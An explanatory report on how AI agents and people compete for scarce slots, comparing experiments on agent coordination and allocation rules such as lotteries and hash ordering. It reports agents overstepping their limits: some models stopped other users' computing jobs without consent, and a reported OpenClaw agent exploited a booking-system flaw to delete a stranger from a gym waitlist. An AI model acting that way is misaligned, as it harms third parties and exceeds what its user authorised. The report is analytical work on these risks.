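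The software can collect all the quotes and shuffle them before the model sees them. This prevents a shop from gaining a better position by answering early, but it does not make the model choose better. A model that always takes the first option would then pick a shop at random, and the customer would pay the average price. Kireyev reversed the order of options to measure models' preferences, not to improve their choices. The same method could serve as a check, because a model that picks a different shop when the order changes is probably not comparing the offers properly. If all that remains is to find the cheapest suitable quote, an ordinary program can do it without position bias.

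Training is another option. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) studied an agent that sells one product and has too few messages to bargain fully with every buyer. General-purpose models tended to concentrate on whoever had made a high bid early on, even though another buyer might have had a larger budget. A model trained with the profit from each deal as its reward learned to probe more buyers before settling on one, and earned substantially more than frontier models. The seller received opening offers from all the buyers before it replied, so the training addressed a failure to explore, not a preference for the fastest reply.

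If only one customer's agent waits to compare quotes, shops will keep investing in speed as long as most other agents accept the first quote. This is a reason for a marketplace to impose a common period for collecting quotes. Waiting is safe while shops have plenty of appointments and keep their quotes open, but when appointments are scarce, an agent that spends a minute collecting quotes may lose the last appointment to another customer.

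## What do AI agents do when they share a resource too small for all of them?

The models of latency races and duplicate requests assume that competitors notice the contest and keep spending until spending more would no longer benefit them. Language-model agents have mostly behaved differently in experiments. When a resource was too small for everyone, many agents did nothing, others all made the same choice at the same time, and some took resources from other agents.

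### One agent for everyone, or one each

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared two ways of serving several people who share a scarce resource. In the first, a single coordinator received everyone's requests and decided for all of them. In the second, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. They also tested separate agents that could not send messages.

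The 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. The team used up to five models in each setting: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. They usually ran each scenario twenty times per arrangement. The two Claude models had these average scores when the separate agents could communicate:

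| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible plan | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of changes merged in time, relative to the best possible plan | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

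### A budget that runs out overnight

In the computing-budget setting, 4, 8 or 16 researchers share one account for overnight jobs that need more tokens than the account has. In one scenario, Nadia needs 72 million tokens for 40 tests that executives will use to decide on a product launch. Omar needs the same amount for 40 routine checks. Viktor needs 54 million for ten experiments, the later ones less useful than the first few. Rosa needs 90 million for a job that can wait until Friday. Together they need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

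All the jobs start automatically within about 25 minutes. If nobody intervenes, together they use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours. Most jobs need fifteen hours, so they would stop about a third of the way through, and an unfinished job scores nothing. The budget would cover all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments, but only if somebody stopped Omar's and Rosa's jobs early.

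Agents that could not communicate scored only 7 percent of the best possible result with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5. Messages helped, but many agents still did nothing, especially in large groups. As the number of agents rose from four to sixteen, the share that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent with Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. In 96 percent of the sixteen-agent runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, no agent attempted anything in the last third of the night.

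The larger groups also had different jobs and budgets, so group size may not explain the whole decline. But Paliskara and colleagues found that the larger groups' lower scores coincided with fewer active agents, later starts and, above all, more tokens used on jobs that never finished.

### Stopping other people's jobs

The written policy let any agent stop any job, including someone else's. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether the other agent had agreed, and the team did not check its judgments against human ones.

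Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. That makes sense, because a good coordinator would also stop Omar's routine checks to make room for Nadia's tests. The score counts the value of all finished jobs, so it rises whether an agent stops a low-value job for the group's sake or to help its own user, and Omar would probably see the two cases the same way.

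The team then added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, to direct the others. Every version of the lead improved the score at every group size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value scored higher than the coordinator in groups of four and eight. But that comparison favours the lead, because the coordinator's only instruction was to do its best for everyone.

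The coordinator and the lead also had honest information, since Omar admitted his checks were routine and Rosa said hers could wait. If the researchers were rivals, each would have a reason to call every job urgent, as with HiveMind's priority levels.

The computing cluster's rules did offer one way to race. The cluster could process at most 400,000 tokens a minute. If total demand exceeded that, the scheduler divided the capacity in proportion to demand, and an agent could raise its demand by giving a job up to 100 workers. An agent's share of the capacity therefore equalled its share of all the workers, just as a trader's chance of winning the duplicates contest equals its share of all the copies.

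Suppose Nadia's agent gave each of her 40 tests ten workers instead of one, while the other jobs kept their 120. Her agent would have 400 of the 520 workers and could use about 77 million tokens before the budget ran out, in principle enough for all her tests. If everyone copied this, their shares would return to where they started. The group would also lose tokens, because the scheduler discards interrupted work, repeats it, and counts both attempts against the budget. Paliskara and colleagues do not list this kind of race among the behaviours they observed.

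### A first-come queue for software changes

In the second setting, four users each want an agent to fix a bug and add the change to a shared program before a release deadline. Every change has to pass automated tests on one or two shared machines, then join a merge queue, which handles changes in the order they arrive. Agents have written instructions to get the most valuable set of changes in and to leave other people's changes alone.

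In the hardest scenario, testing all four changes on a single machine would take 130 minutes, and only 105 remain. The most important change closes a security hole that the company is about to announce. The next two fix a bug that is delaying customers' launches and a bug that corrupts files, and the least important corrects some examples in the documentation. The best plan is to drop the documentation change and merge the other three. A coordinator achieved 79 percent of that plan's value with either Claude model, compared with 65 percent for separate Opus 5 agents and 55 percent for separate Sonnet 5 agents.

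Across the three scenarios in this setting, the separate agents merged only 19 to 49 percent of pairs of changes in order of value. A random order would get half of the pairs right, and the coordinator got 97 to 100 percent right.

First-come ordering probably contributed, because an easy fix can be ready before an important one. But the coordinator used the same queue and still merged the changes in nearly the right order. It could hold back a less valuable change, whereas each separate agent had a user waiting for that agent's change.

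Telling every agent the release manager's order of importance raised the hardest scenario's score from 65 to 97 percent with Opus 5 and from 55 to 67 percent with Sonnet 5. With an additional instruction that the owner of the last change should stand down, Sonnet 5 scored 95 percent, but Opus 5 scored only 83 percent. Each result comes from about five runs, so the differences between instructions are uncertain. Adding a lead without guidance lowered the scores to 38 and 44 percent.

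The queue remained first-come, first-served. The software did not enforce the ranking the agents followed, so an agent with an urgent change relied on the others to let it pass. Colleagues working on one release have a reason to do that, unlike ten customers who want the same repair slot.

### Acting too early and giving way too easily

An agent can also do harm by acting early when it gains nothing from being first. In the group-order setting, one person might ask for only a side dish, or offer to pay more than an equal share so that the others pay less. Any agent could complete the order. With every model, a coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as separate agents did.

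In 94 to 99 percent of completed runs, one of the separate agents sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues then repeated the failed runs with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, the request survived in 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs and 62 percent of the Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 46 and 30 percent when they repeated the runs unchanged.

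In the clinic, by contrast, agents often took too little. The calendar was full, so an agent could book an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 agents booked a later day for 57 to 75 percent of the patients whose deadline they missed. Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waitlist place or advice. With Opus 5, success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent when agents were given firm instructions to book a visit the same day, plus two others about following up information and finishing the booking. How readily an agent displaces somebody therefore depends on the model and its instructions, as well as on what the system allows.

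### When identical agents crowd one server

Agents can waste capacity even when none interferes with another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), sixteen agents each had one job to complete before a deadline. In every round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. If a server received more requests than it could handle, a lottery determined which ones it handled.

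In one test, sixteen agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each had one job to send to either of two servers. Server A could handle six jobs a round and server B could handle two, so a good scheduler would have finished all sixteen in two rounds. The agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all twelve groups, all sixteen agents first chose A, which picked six by lottery. The ten that lost all switched to B, and the eight that remained after that all went back to A, so each group needed four rounds. When the researchers hid the request counts, the agents finished sooner, because those rejected by A mostly tried it again instead of switching together.

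The main experiment isolates the final decision. Server A had failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents had jobs left and one round to finish them, and all nine saw a record showing that somebody had just used A successfully. A could again handle six jobs and B two. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

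| Agents choosing A | Agents choosing B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 0 | 9 | 2 |

The agents could not see each other's choices. If they all have the same information, they can do no better than each choosing A with the same probability. The best probability is about 74 percent, which completes 7.40 jobs on average. The agents still fill all eight places only about 54 percent of the time, because too many of them sometimes choose the same server by chance.

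Most models did much worse than that. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to A, leaving B idle, and completed about six jobs on average. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, sending about two-thirds of its requests to the smaller server and completing 4.88 jobs.

Selfishness does not explain this crowding. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a six-in-nine chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B. An agent that cared only about its own job and expected the others to choose A would have chosen B. The agents did not know that nine of them were left, but Haiku still chose A every time when told.

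Ezaki and colleagues then also gave each agent a number between 0 and 1, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. The researchers used the same set of numbers in both cases and changed only the grouping.

| Model | Jobs completed, no number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
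|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents apparently used the number as a cue for whether to choose B. In an earlier test with different numbers, they never chose B when their number was below 0.7, but did so in 44 of 66 cases when it was higher. A shared number gave every agent in a group the same cue, and seven of 24 Sol groups sent most of their requests to B, where only two could succeed.

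An explicit rule helped Haiku, which had ignored its number when given no rule for using it. When told to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. Luna did not benefit as expected. Even agents that follow the rule perfectly can miss the best split, because how many of them draw a low number varies. A scheduler that assigned seven jobs to A and two to B would complete eight jobs every time.

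Crowding onto one server does no harm if that server can handle all the agents in time. When the researchers left only six jobs, or gave the nine agents a second round, Haiku's agents still all chose A and lost nothing.

### Do more sophisticated agents cope better with scarcity?

How AI agents behave when they share a limited resource depends on how scarce it is, according to *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026). The study simulates seven devices that share a resource with room for one to six of them. In each round, every device either tries to use the resource or holds back, and the system overloads if too many try.

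In the simplest population, each device tries to use the resource with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of devices. The more sophisticated populations use several language models to predict demand. Their devices also learn from experience whether to follow the prediction or do the opposite, and in the final version they form groups with devices that behave similarly.

The simple population overloaded the system least when there was room for fewer than about half of the devices, and the sophisticated ones did when there was room for more. In Johnson's example, seven electric cars share a set of charging stations. With two stations, a ratio of 0.29, the study recommends giving all the cars the same cheap software. With five, a ratio of 0.71, it recommends diverse models that learn.

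With room for one device, each member of the simple population tries in one round out of seven, so two or more try at once and overload the system in about 26 percent of rounds. The most sophisticated population overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds. With room for five, the simple population still overloads the system in about 36 percent of rounds, while the sophisticated populations overloaded it in close to zero percent.

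Much of this result follows from how Johnson set up the populations. The simple devices' probability of trying is calculated from the capacity, so their average demand equals it. The sophisticated devices tended to split into two opposing groups of about three, plus one lone device. A group of three is too large for one or two places but fits into five.

In the final version, the average number of devices that tried to use the resource stayed at three or four even when there was room for more. The devices avoided overload partly by leaving places empty, which the measure doesn't count as a failure. An operator that cared about unused charging stations might therefore rank the populations differently.

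The models were also tiny and old by current standards. They were versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT with 124 to 410 million parameters, and they only predicted the next number in a sequence, with no further reasoning. Johnson chose them to represent software that runs on small devices without an internet connection. The study cites an experiment by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than smaller models in the same game, but those three are also out of date.

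The game's scoring limits what it can show about competition, because devices can score without using the resource. A device scores a point if it tries and there is room, or if it holds back and the system overloads. When there was room for only one device, some scored in 84 percent of rounds, mostly by holding back. An agent that holds back from the contest for the repair slot, by contrast, gets nothing.

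### Changing the list instead of racing

An agent might change the order that the system records instead of racing for an early place in it. ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that an AI assistant had done this to a gym waitlist in Australia.

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes a man named Andrew who was fourth on the waitlist for a popular gym class. He asked his agent, which was built on the open-source program OpenClaw and used Anthropic's Claude as its model, whether it could move him to the top. The agent reported that it had exploited a security flaw in the booking system to remove the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third.

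He told it to undo the change, but it could not. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the back of the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-security agency, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal. ASD called the incident an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended.

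Accounts differ on when the agent removed the stranger. The Next Web reports that it did so while testing what it could do, before Andrew asked about the waitlist. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places the removal after the request. The order matters for judging whether the agent was acting on an instruction, but in both accounts the agent chose the method.

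A slower clock or a higher fee would not have stopped the agent, because it gained a place without being faster than anyone, sending extra requests or paying. Other ordering rules would be just as vulnerable if one customer could delete another's lottery entry or bid. The remedy is to check that whoever cancels a request has the right to do so. The computing cluster in *Worse Together* deliberately had no such check, and some models regularly took advantage of this.

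A single incident cannot show how often agents do this, but it does show that an operator who studies only the incentive to be fast may overlook an easier way to get ahead. An agent competing with nine others for the $10 slot would not need to send 90 copies of its request if it could cancel the other nine agents' requests.

### Would AI agents race if they could?

The passivity and crowding in these experiments are weak evidence that AI agents won't race, because most of them gave the agents no way to race. Ezaki and colleagues allowed each agent one request per round and collected every agent's choice before admitting any agent, so answering quickly brought no advantage. In *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), agents need two shared items at once and can block each other if each takes one and waits. If two agents ask for the same item at the same moment, the lower-numbered agent gets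 it, so speed doesn't help there either.

The trading simulation by Kang and colleagues rewarded speed, but the researchers set each agent's speed, and agents could not spend their profits on a faster model. In the merge queue, an agent could get ahead by finishing its work sooner, but the hardest scenario had no extra test machines to use.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) is the closest test of the economic logic. In it, agents using Gemini Pro bid for shares of a divisible resource. Each agent's share equals its bid divided by the total of all bids, and it pays its bid whatever share it gets. The payoff has the same form as in the duplicates contest, except that agents spend on bids instead of copies. For two agents and a resource worth 2, the equilibrium bid is 0.5. Each agent would receive half the resource, worth 1, and keep 0.5 after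 paying. Together they would spend half the resource's value, as two agents would on copies of a request for the repair slot.

When Yao and colleagues told the agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, the agents reached this equilibrium through repeated play. In a different prompt covering ten rounds, the researchers explained that if all the agents cut their bids by the same proportion, they would get the same shares for less money. They also advised the agents to signal cooperation with a low bid and punish anyone who exploited it. The agents then reduced their bids and came close to the best joint result. In one round, an agent that bid 0.1 against 0.2 made a profit of 0.57, more than in equilibrium, although its share had fallen to a third.

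The cooperation depended on conditions that a contest for a repair slot may lack. In groups of more than two, it failed when agents could see only the total of all bids, not each agent's bid. In a related game about how much to produce, agents became more selfish as the end approached, and in the final round each did whatever was best for itself. The ten agents that want the slot may never compete again, and none can see how many copies the others have sent.

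So language-model agents can find the competitive level of spending when the prompt states the payoff formula and tells them to consider only the present. This does not show that an agent would discover by itself that sending copies of a booking request would help. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have let language-model agents buy speed or send extra copies of a request to win a single prize.

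Related work has the same gap. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, found no published comparison for Tullock contests, in which a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, or for all-pay auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays. *The Bidding Games* (2025) trained software to bid for transaction positions on the Polygon blockchain, but it used reinforcement learning and not a language model.

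Commercial AI services already send several requests for the same thing, though not to beat rivals. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) measured how AI search services fetch web pages for their users. The service run by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sent a median of six requests per question, many of them at the same time, whether or not the website was responding normally. When a website returned an error that specified a ten-second delay before retrying, every service either gave up or retried without respecting the delay. If software that behaved this way booked appointments, it would send duplicate requests even if no model had decided to compete.

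An owner can also make an agent race when it would otherwise wait. If customers keep losing appointments, the company behind their agent could change its instructions, or use ordinary code to send duplicate requests, as blockchain traders do. An operator therefore needs evidence beyond how a language model behaves by default.

Researchers could run a cheap, direct test by giving ten agents a budget, a single slot to compete for that is worth $10 to each agent's principal, and a booking tool that charges one cent per request. The duplicates model predicts that each agent would send 90 requests. The researchers could tell some groups the rule in advance and leave others to work it out from repeated losses. If the agents in both kinds of group sent one request each, the researchers could replace one agent in each group with a program that sends 86 and see whether the other nine respond.

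## Can a fixed order or a lottery remove the race?

An operator can stop rewarding speed by ranking requests on something other than arrival time. If the repair shop collects requests until noon and then applies a fixed order or draws lots, an agent that asks at 9:00 has no advantage over one that asks at 11:59. The agents may still compete in other ways, such as by seeking a better identifier, writing a request that ranks well or getting more entries in the draw.

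### Ranking agents by identifier

Suppose the shop gives the slot to the agent with the lowest customer number. Nobody gains by sending a request sooner or sending it twice, but customer 1 wins every contest it enters. If the same ten agents compete for a $10 slot every week, the lowest number is worth $520 a year. Each of the other nine agents gets the slot only when no agent with a lower number wants it.

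A low number is then worth competing for. If the shop issues numbers in order of registration, principals will race to register. If customers can sell their accounts, a buyer would pay up to $520 to hold the lowest number for a year. Principals can spend as much on one race for a lasting advantage as on many small races.

The shop could instead rotate the ranking so that each customer comes first one week in ten. This spreads the slots evenly, but a customer with two accounts gets two turns, and a customer whose car breaks down in a week when they rank low has to wait.

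### Searching for a request that ranks well

Ranking requests by their hashes, which are numbers computed from the requests' text, avoids permanently favouring any customer, because a customer's next request will have a different hash. But an agent can keep rewording its request until it ranks well, since the same text always produces the same hash and changing a single character produces an unrelated one.

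Suppose hashes run from 0 to 999 and the lowest wins. Agent A's request hashes to 731. Adding "please" gives 402, adding a full stop instead gives 655, and a fourth wording gives 58. All four ask for the same appointment, and A sends only the one that hashes to 58. If A knew that its best rival had a hash of 94, each new wording would have a 9.4 percent chance of beating it, so A would need about eleven attempts on average. Another agent trying to beat 58 would then need about seventeen.

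If the agents cannot see each other's requests, every wording that anyone tries is equally likely to have the lowest hash. An agent that tries 91 wordings against nine rivals who try one each wins 91 percent of the time. This is the same contest as the one over duplicate requests, except that agents make more attempts instead of sending more copies. If a cent pays for a million attempts, each of the ten agents would make about 90 million, and together they would spend about $9 on a $10 slot. These figures are approximate because an agent can also stop as soon as it finds a low hash. The shop's server can easily handle the ten requests it receives, but the agents waste as much as before.

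*SoK: Transparent Dishonesty*, a 2019 survey of front-running on blockchains, describes the same weakness in a rule that sorts transactions by hash. It concludes that the rule offers marginal protection at best, and could make attacks worse by letting a late transaction jump ahead of ones that miners received much earlier. Attackers on the early XRP Ledger, a payments blockchain, could also get ahead of a victim's transaction by generating one with a lower identifier, according to *Quick Order Fairness* (2023).

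The computation needed to search for a favorable hash depends on how many requests are ranked together. *Transaction ordering*, a note about the Ethereum program Geth, considers a block of 256 transactions sorted by hash. A trader would have to create and sign about 256 versions of a transaction to land in one particular place. A rival would need about 512 to beat that one, and a third trader about 1,024. Ordinary users could also search for a low hash before sending, which would make them harder to overtake. This protects users who have enough computing power to search, but agents with more computing power can search more.

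A better remedy is to make the order depend partly on a number that nobody can know while composing a request. The XRP Ledger's developers did this by shuffling transactions with a number derived from the whole accepted set. *EIP-7956* (Aryaethn, 2025), a draft proposal for Ethereum, would combine each transaction's hash with a fresh random number for every block. Only the builder, who assembles the block, could predict that number.

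That exception matters because the builder also chooses which transactions to include. A rival proposal, *Deterministic transaction execution ordering using only the transactions*, argues that a builder who wins several blocks in a row could predict the numbers and search for a favourable order. It proposes computing the order from the block's own transactions instead. But a builder could still swap transactions in and out until it got an order it liked, and would need only about eight tries to get an outcome with a one in eight chance.

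If agents cannot predict the ranking, the rule works like a lottery. Rewording a request no longer helps, but sending more requests does.

### How much work each rule lets through

A rule that removes the reward for speed is of little use if it also prevents agents from getting anything done. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) compares five rules for agents that move around a grid and cannot occupy the same square. One handles requests as they arrive. Three collect the requests for each step and rank the agents, one by fixed identifier, one by random ticket and one by rotating priority. The last rejects every request involved in a conflict.

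The team first set up eight situations with six agents each and tried all 720 possible arrival orders under each rule, for a total of 28,800 trials. Under the four rules that collect requests, arrival order never changed the agents' final positions when the priorities or tickets were held constant. When the system handled requests as they arrived, one situation had four possible outcomes and another had six.

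A separate set of 2,160 longer runs tested whether agents could reach their goals within 24 steps. In the hardest version of one task, six agents had to get through a doorway. Each rule had 24 runs, with these results:

| Rule | Agents that reached their goal | Agents that failed to move at least eight times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every conflict | 31% | 69% |
| Arrival order | 90% | 4% |
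| Fixed identifier | 92% | 8% |
| Random tickets | 90% | 7% |
| Rotating priority | 89% | 8% |

Rejecting all conflicting requests treats all agents alike but leaves most of them stuck. In another task, four agents had to visit the same central square and return. None finished under the rejection rule, while all four finished under each of the other rules.

The other four rules hardly differ in the doorway task, with 128 to 132 of 144 agents reaching their goal under each. These results give no reason to prefer any one of a lottery, a fixed ranking or arrival order, so the choice has to depend on the incentives each rule gives agents.

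The experiment could not test those incentives because its agents were scripted to follow the shortest path to their goals. They could not change their identifiers, search for a better hash or send extra requests. The 90 percent result for random tickets is therefore no evidence of how a lottery would work among agents that try to exploit it. Rejecting every conflict would probably do even worse among such agents, since a rival could block the repair slot by requesting it.

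### One chance for each request

If the shop draws one request at random, each copy is another ticket, so the ten agents again send 90 copies each. The copies formula fits a lottery even better than a first-come queue, because every ticket has the same chance of being drawn.

Geth's developers have tried both rules. According to *Transaction ordering*, the program used to order transactions offering the same price at random, which gave traders a reason to send a hundred copies instead of one. The developers then switched to ranking them by arrival time, which made extra copies less useful but encouraged traders to run computers that connected to many others, sent out their owner's transactions and did nothing else for the network.

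A lottery with one entry per principal would remove both incentives. The software in the two-server experiment could enforce such a limit, but an open system has to find out which requests come from the same principal.

The company Status's sale of a digital token in June 2017 shows what can happen when a system counts addresses instead. Status capped the amount that each deposit could buy, to leave room for smaller investors. F2Pool, a mining pool with about 23 percent of Ethereum's computing power, got round the cap by putting money into 30 new addresses before the sale. It then sent 31 purchases from its addresses, each within the cap, and used its own mining power to get them into blocks, the front-running survey found.

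### What happened when people drew lots for appointments

The most relevant experiment on bookings used people instead of AI agents. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021) studied free appointments at public offices. The German Foreign Office had asked the team for help because scalpers were booking visa appointments as soon as they appeared and selling them for up to $500.

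Consulates checked applicants' identities, but scalpers had found a way around this. They booked every free slot under invented names and then looked for customers. When somebody paid, the scalper cancelled a false booking and rebooked the slot in the customer's name before ordinary applicants could react. Slots that scalpers failed to sell often led to no-shows.

The team's alternative collects applications for a period, such as a day, and then allocates the slots by lottery if applications outnumber slots. Each person may apply once, and a cancelled slot goes into the next draw. A scalper can still enter thousands of invented names and win most of the slots, but cannot transfer them to customers. The scalper can serve a customer only by entering that customer's real name, which has the same chance in the draw as if the customer had applied directly, so the customer has no reason to pay.

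The design needs both a random draw and slots that can't be transferred. If scalpers could transfer slots, they would enter the draw many times and sell what they won. If slots were tied to names but still went to the fastest applicant, customers would pay scalpers to apply quickly on their behalf.

Hakimov and colleagues tested the two systems with 240 participants in groups of six. One member of each group played the scalper, who could pay 150 points to enter the market and then set a price. Either three or five of the others wanted one of four slots, each worth between 50 and 100 points to them. Every group played 40 rounds, in blocks of five, and went through each combination of system and demand twice. The second time, the results were as follows:

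| System | People seeking the four slots | Scalpers who entered | Scalpers' average profit, points per round | Seekers' average payoff, points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-come | 5 | 79% | 23 | 37 |
| First-come | 3 | 47% | about −20 | 55 |
| Lottery | 5 | 20.5% | −23 | 69 |
| Lottery | 3 | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

The team scaled up the payoffs for five seekers because only four could get a slot. With five seekers, both systems filled about 90 percent of the slots by the end, but under the lottery, seekers did not have to buy slots from a scalper.

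Every group played the first-come rounds before the lottery rounds, so experience might explain some of the improvement. But when the groups then returned to first-come booking, most of the scalpers came back, which makes it much more likely that the rule caused the difference.

Scalpers might earn more from AI agents than they did from these participants. Under first-come booking, participants refused about a quarter of the offers that would have left them better off, perhaps to punish the scalper. An agent instructed to get the best result for its principal might accept such offers. The model, which assumes that seekers accept all of them, predicts a profit of 70 points with five seekers, three times what scalpers earned.

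A refundable deposit is a simpler remedy, but it doesn't always work. In an appendix to the published article, Hakimov and colleagues give an example in which 20 people want 15 appointments, which they value at between 10 and 100. A scalper loses a deposit of 2 on every false booking, but still enters, charges 28 and sells to everyone who values an appointment at more than 35.5. An applicant just above that level has a 97 percent chance of getting a slot through the scalper and a 21 percent chance without a scalper.

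The lottery makes applicants wait for the draw and doesn't account for how much each of them needs the appointment. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving extra tickets to people who have waited longest or have urgent needs.

### Tying an agent to its principal

The appointment lottery relies on someone checking names when people arrive. It is unlikely to work where such checks are impractical, as at concerts and major sporting events, according to *Black market for appointments* (2021), an American Economic Association summary of the study.

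For a repair, the shop could enter each car's registration number in the draw and serve only the car that won. An agent could still enter invented numbers, but winning with one would not get its principal's car repaired. The shop would learn little it would not have learned anyway. It would still lose some appointments if somebody flooded the draw with invented numbers out of malice, because the lottery removes only the profit from false entries.

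Computing time is harder to protect this way because nobody has to appear in person to use it, and an agent that wins an hour on a server can run anybody's job. The operator therefore has to identify principals before the draw, and a weak check may not be enough. As in the earlier example of extra accounts, a second entry against nine rivals is worth 82 cents. If a spare phone number or payment card costs less than that per contest, agents will use several.

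A stronger check could limit each digital credential to one entry. An organisation that has verified the principal, such as a bank or a government office, would issue the credential, and the principal would authorise an agent to use it. If every operator sees the same credential, they can combine their records and work out where a person has sought medical appointments, visas and repairs. A credential that shows each operator a different code would prevent this. Each operator could still recognise a second entry in its own draw without learning the person's name, but everyone would depend on the issuer to give each person only one credential.

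Strict identification can also exclude people who are unable to get a credential because they lack a passport, a bank account or a smartphone. At a consulate, these may be the people who most need an appointment. If agents can book only with a credential from an approved issuer, that issuer can decide who takes part.

It is not always clear who counts as one principal, either. A company could enter once for each subsidiary, and a family of five could enter five times for a single campsite. A booking service might send a thousand requests for a thousand real customers, and treating it as one principal would leave each customer with almost no chance.

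Keiwan Wind, a professor of information systems interviewed in *The AI in the line* (Isaacs, 2026), expects agents to evade bot detection by varying their timing and using many accounts. Wind also thinks that detecting a bot does not show whom it acts for or how much that person or organisation is acquiring. One agent helping one person use a website may be legitimate, but hundreds buying for a single reseller are not.

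Wind would also like systems to consider applicants' previous failed attempts, accessibility needs and, in some cases, distance from the service. These adjustments could make access fairer, but the operator would have to keep each person's application history and might need to know about a disability or a home address.

### A lottery weighted by bids

*Time Is Money* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) proposes PRECEDE, a lottery for blockchains that discourages extra entries without identifying anyone. It is meant for a user who finds an opportunity first but must reveal it by sending a transaction, which an attacker can then copy.

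Each request has a bid, *b*, and a weight of *b*ᵏ. The system draws the winner at random, with each request's chance proportional to its weight. If *k* is zero, every request has the same chance, and if *k* is very large, the highest bid almost always wins. PRECEDE uses a value in between, so a higher bid improves a request's chance but doesn't guarantee a win.

The winner receives a prize worth *R* and pays its full bid. A loser pays a share of its bid, *γ*, because even a failed transaction uses some computation. If the user's bid has weight *W*, an attacker who bids *b* wins with probability *q* = *b*ᵏ/(*b*ᵏ + *W*) and can expect to gain

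*q* × (*R* − *b*) − (1 − *q*) × *γ* × *b*.

A small bid will probably lose, and the attacker still pays part of it. A large bid will probably win but uses up most of the prize. If the user's bid is high enough, no bid in between is profitable either. The lowest first bid that achieves this is

*R* × [(*k* − 1)ᵏ⁻¹/(*γ* × *k*ᵏ)]^(1/*k*).

For a prize worth $10, with *γ* = 0.5 and *k* = 3, the user has to bid $6.67. An attacker who sees that bid has these choices:

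| Attacker's bid | Chance of winning | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 8% | −$0.79 |
| $5.00 | 30% | −$0.27 |
| $6.67 | 50% | $0 |
| $9.00 | 71% | −$0.59 |

The attacker can at best break even, so it has no reason to enter. The user wins unopposed and keeps $3.33. If the user had bid only $5, the attacker could have bid $6 and expected to gain $1.43.

### Why extra copies don't pay

The power *k* also determines whether it pays to split a bid among several requests. The most tempting case is a principal who faces no competition and sends two bids of $1 each. One wins and costs $1, and the other loses and costs *γ* dollars, for a total of 1 + *γ*. Their combined weight is 2, and a single bid with the same weight would cost 2^(1/*k*) dollars. The single bid is at least as cheap if 2^(1/*k*) is no more than 1 + *γ*, which means that

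*k* ≥ ln 2/ln(1 + *γ*).

With *γ* = 0.5, this is 0.693/0.405, so *k* must be at least 1.71. At *k* = 1.5, the single bid would cost $1.59 and the two separate bids $1.50, so splitting would be cheaper. At *k* = 3, the single bid would cost only $1.26. Chen, Zheng and colleagues prove that the same condition is enough for any number of requests and competitors. The number of accounts sending the copies makes no difference, so the operator doesn't need to know who sent them.

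The condition also ensures that the deterring bid is lower than the prize. The user keeps $2.39 at *k* = 1.71 and does best at *k* = 3, but the necessary bid rises again when *k* is above 3.

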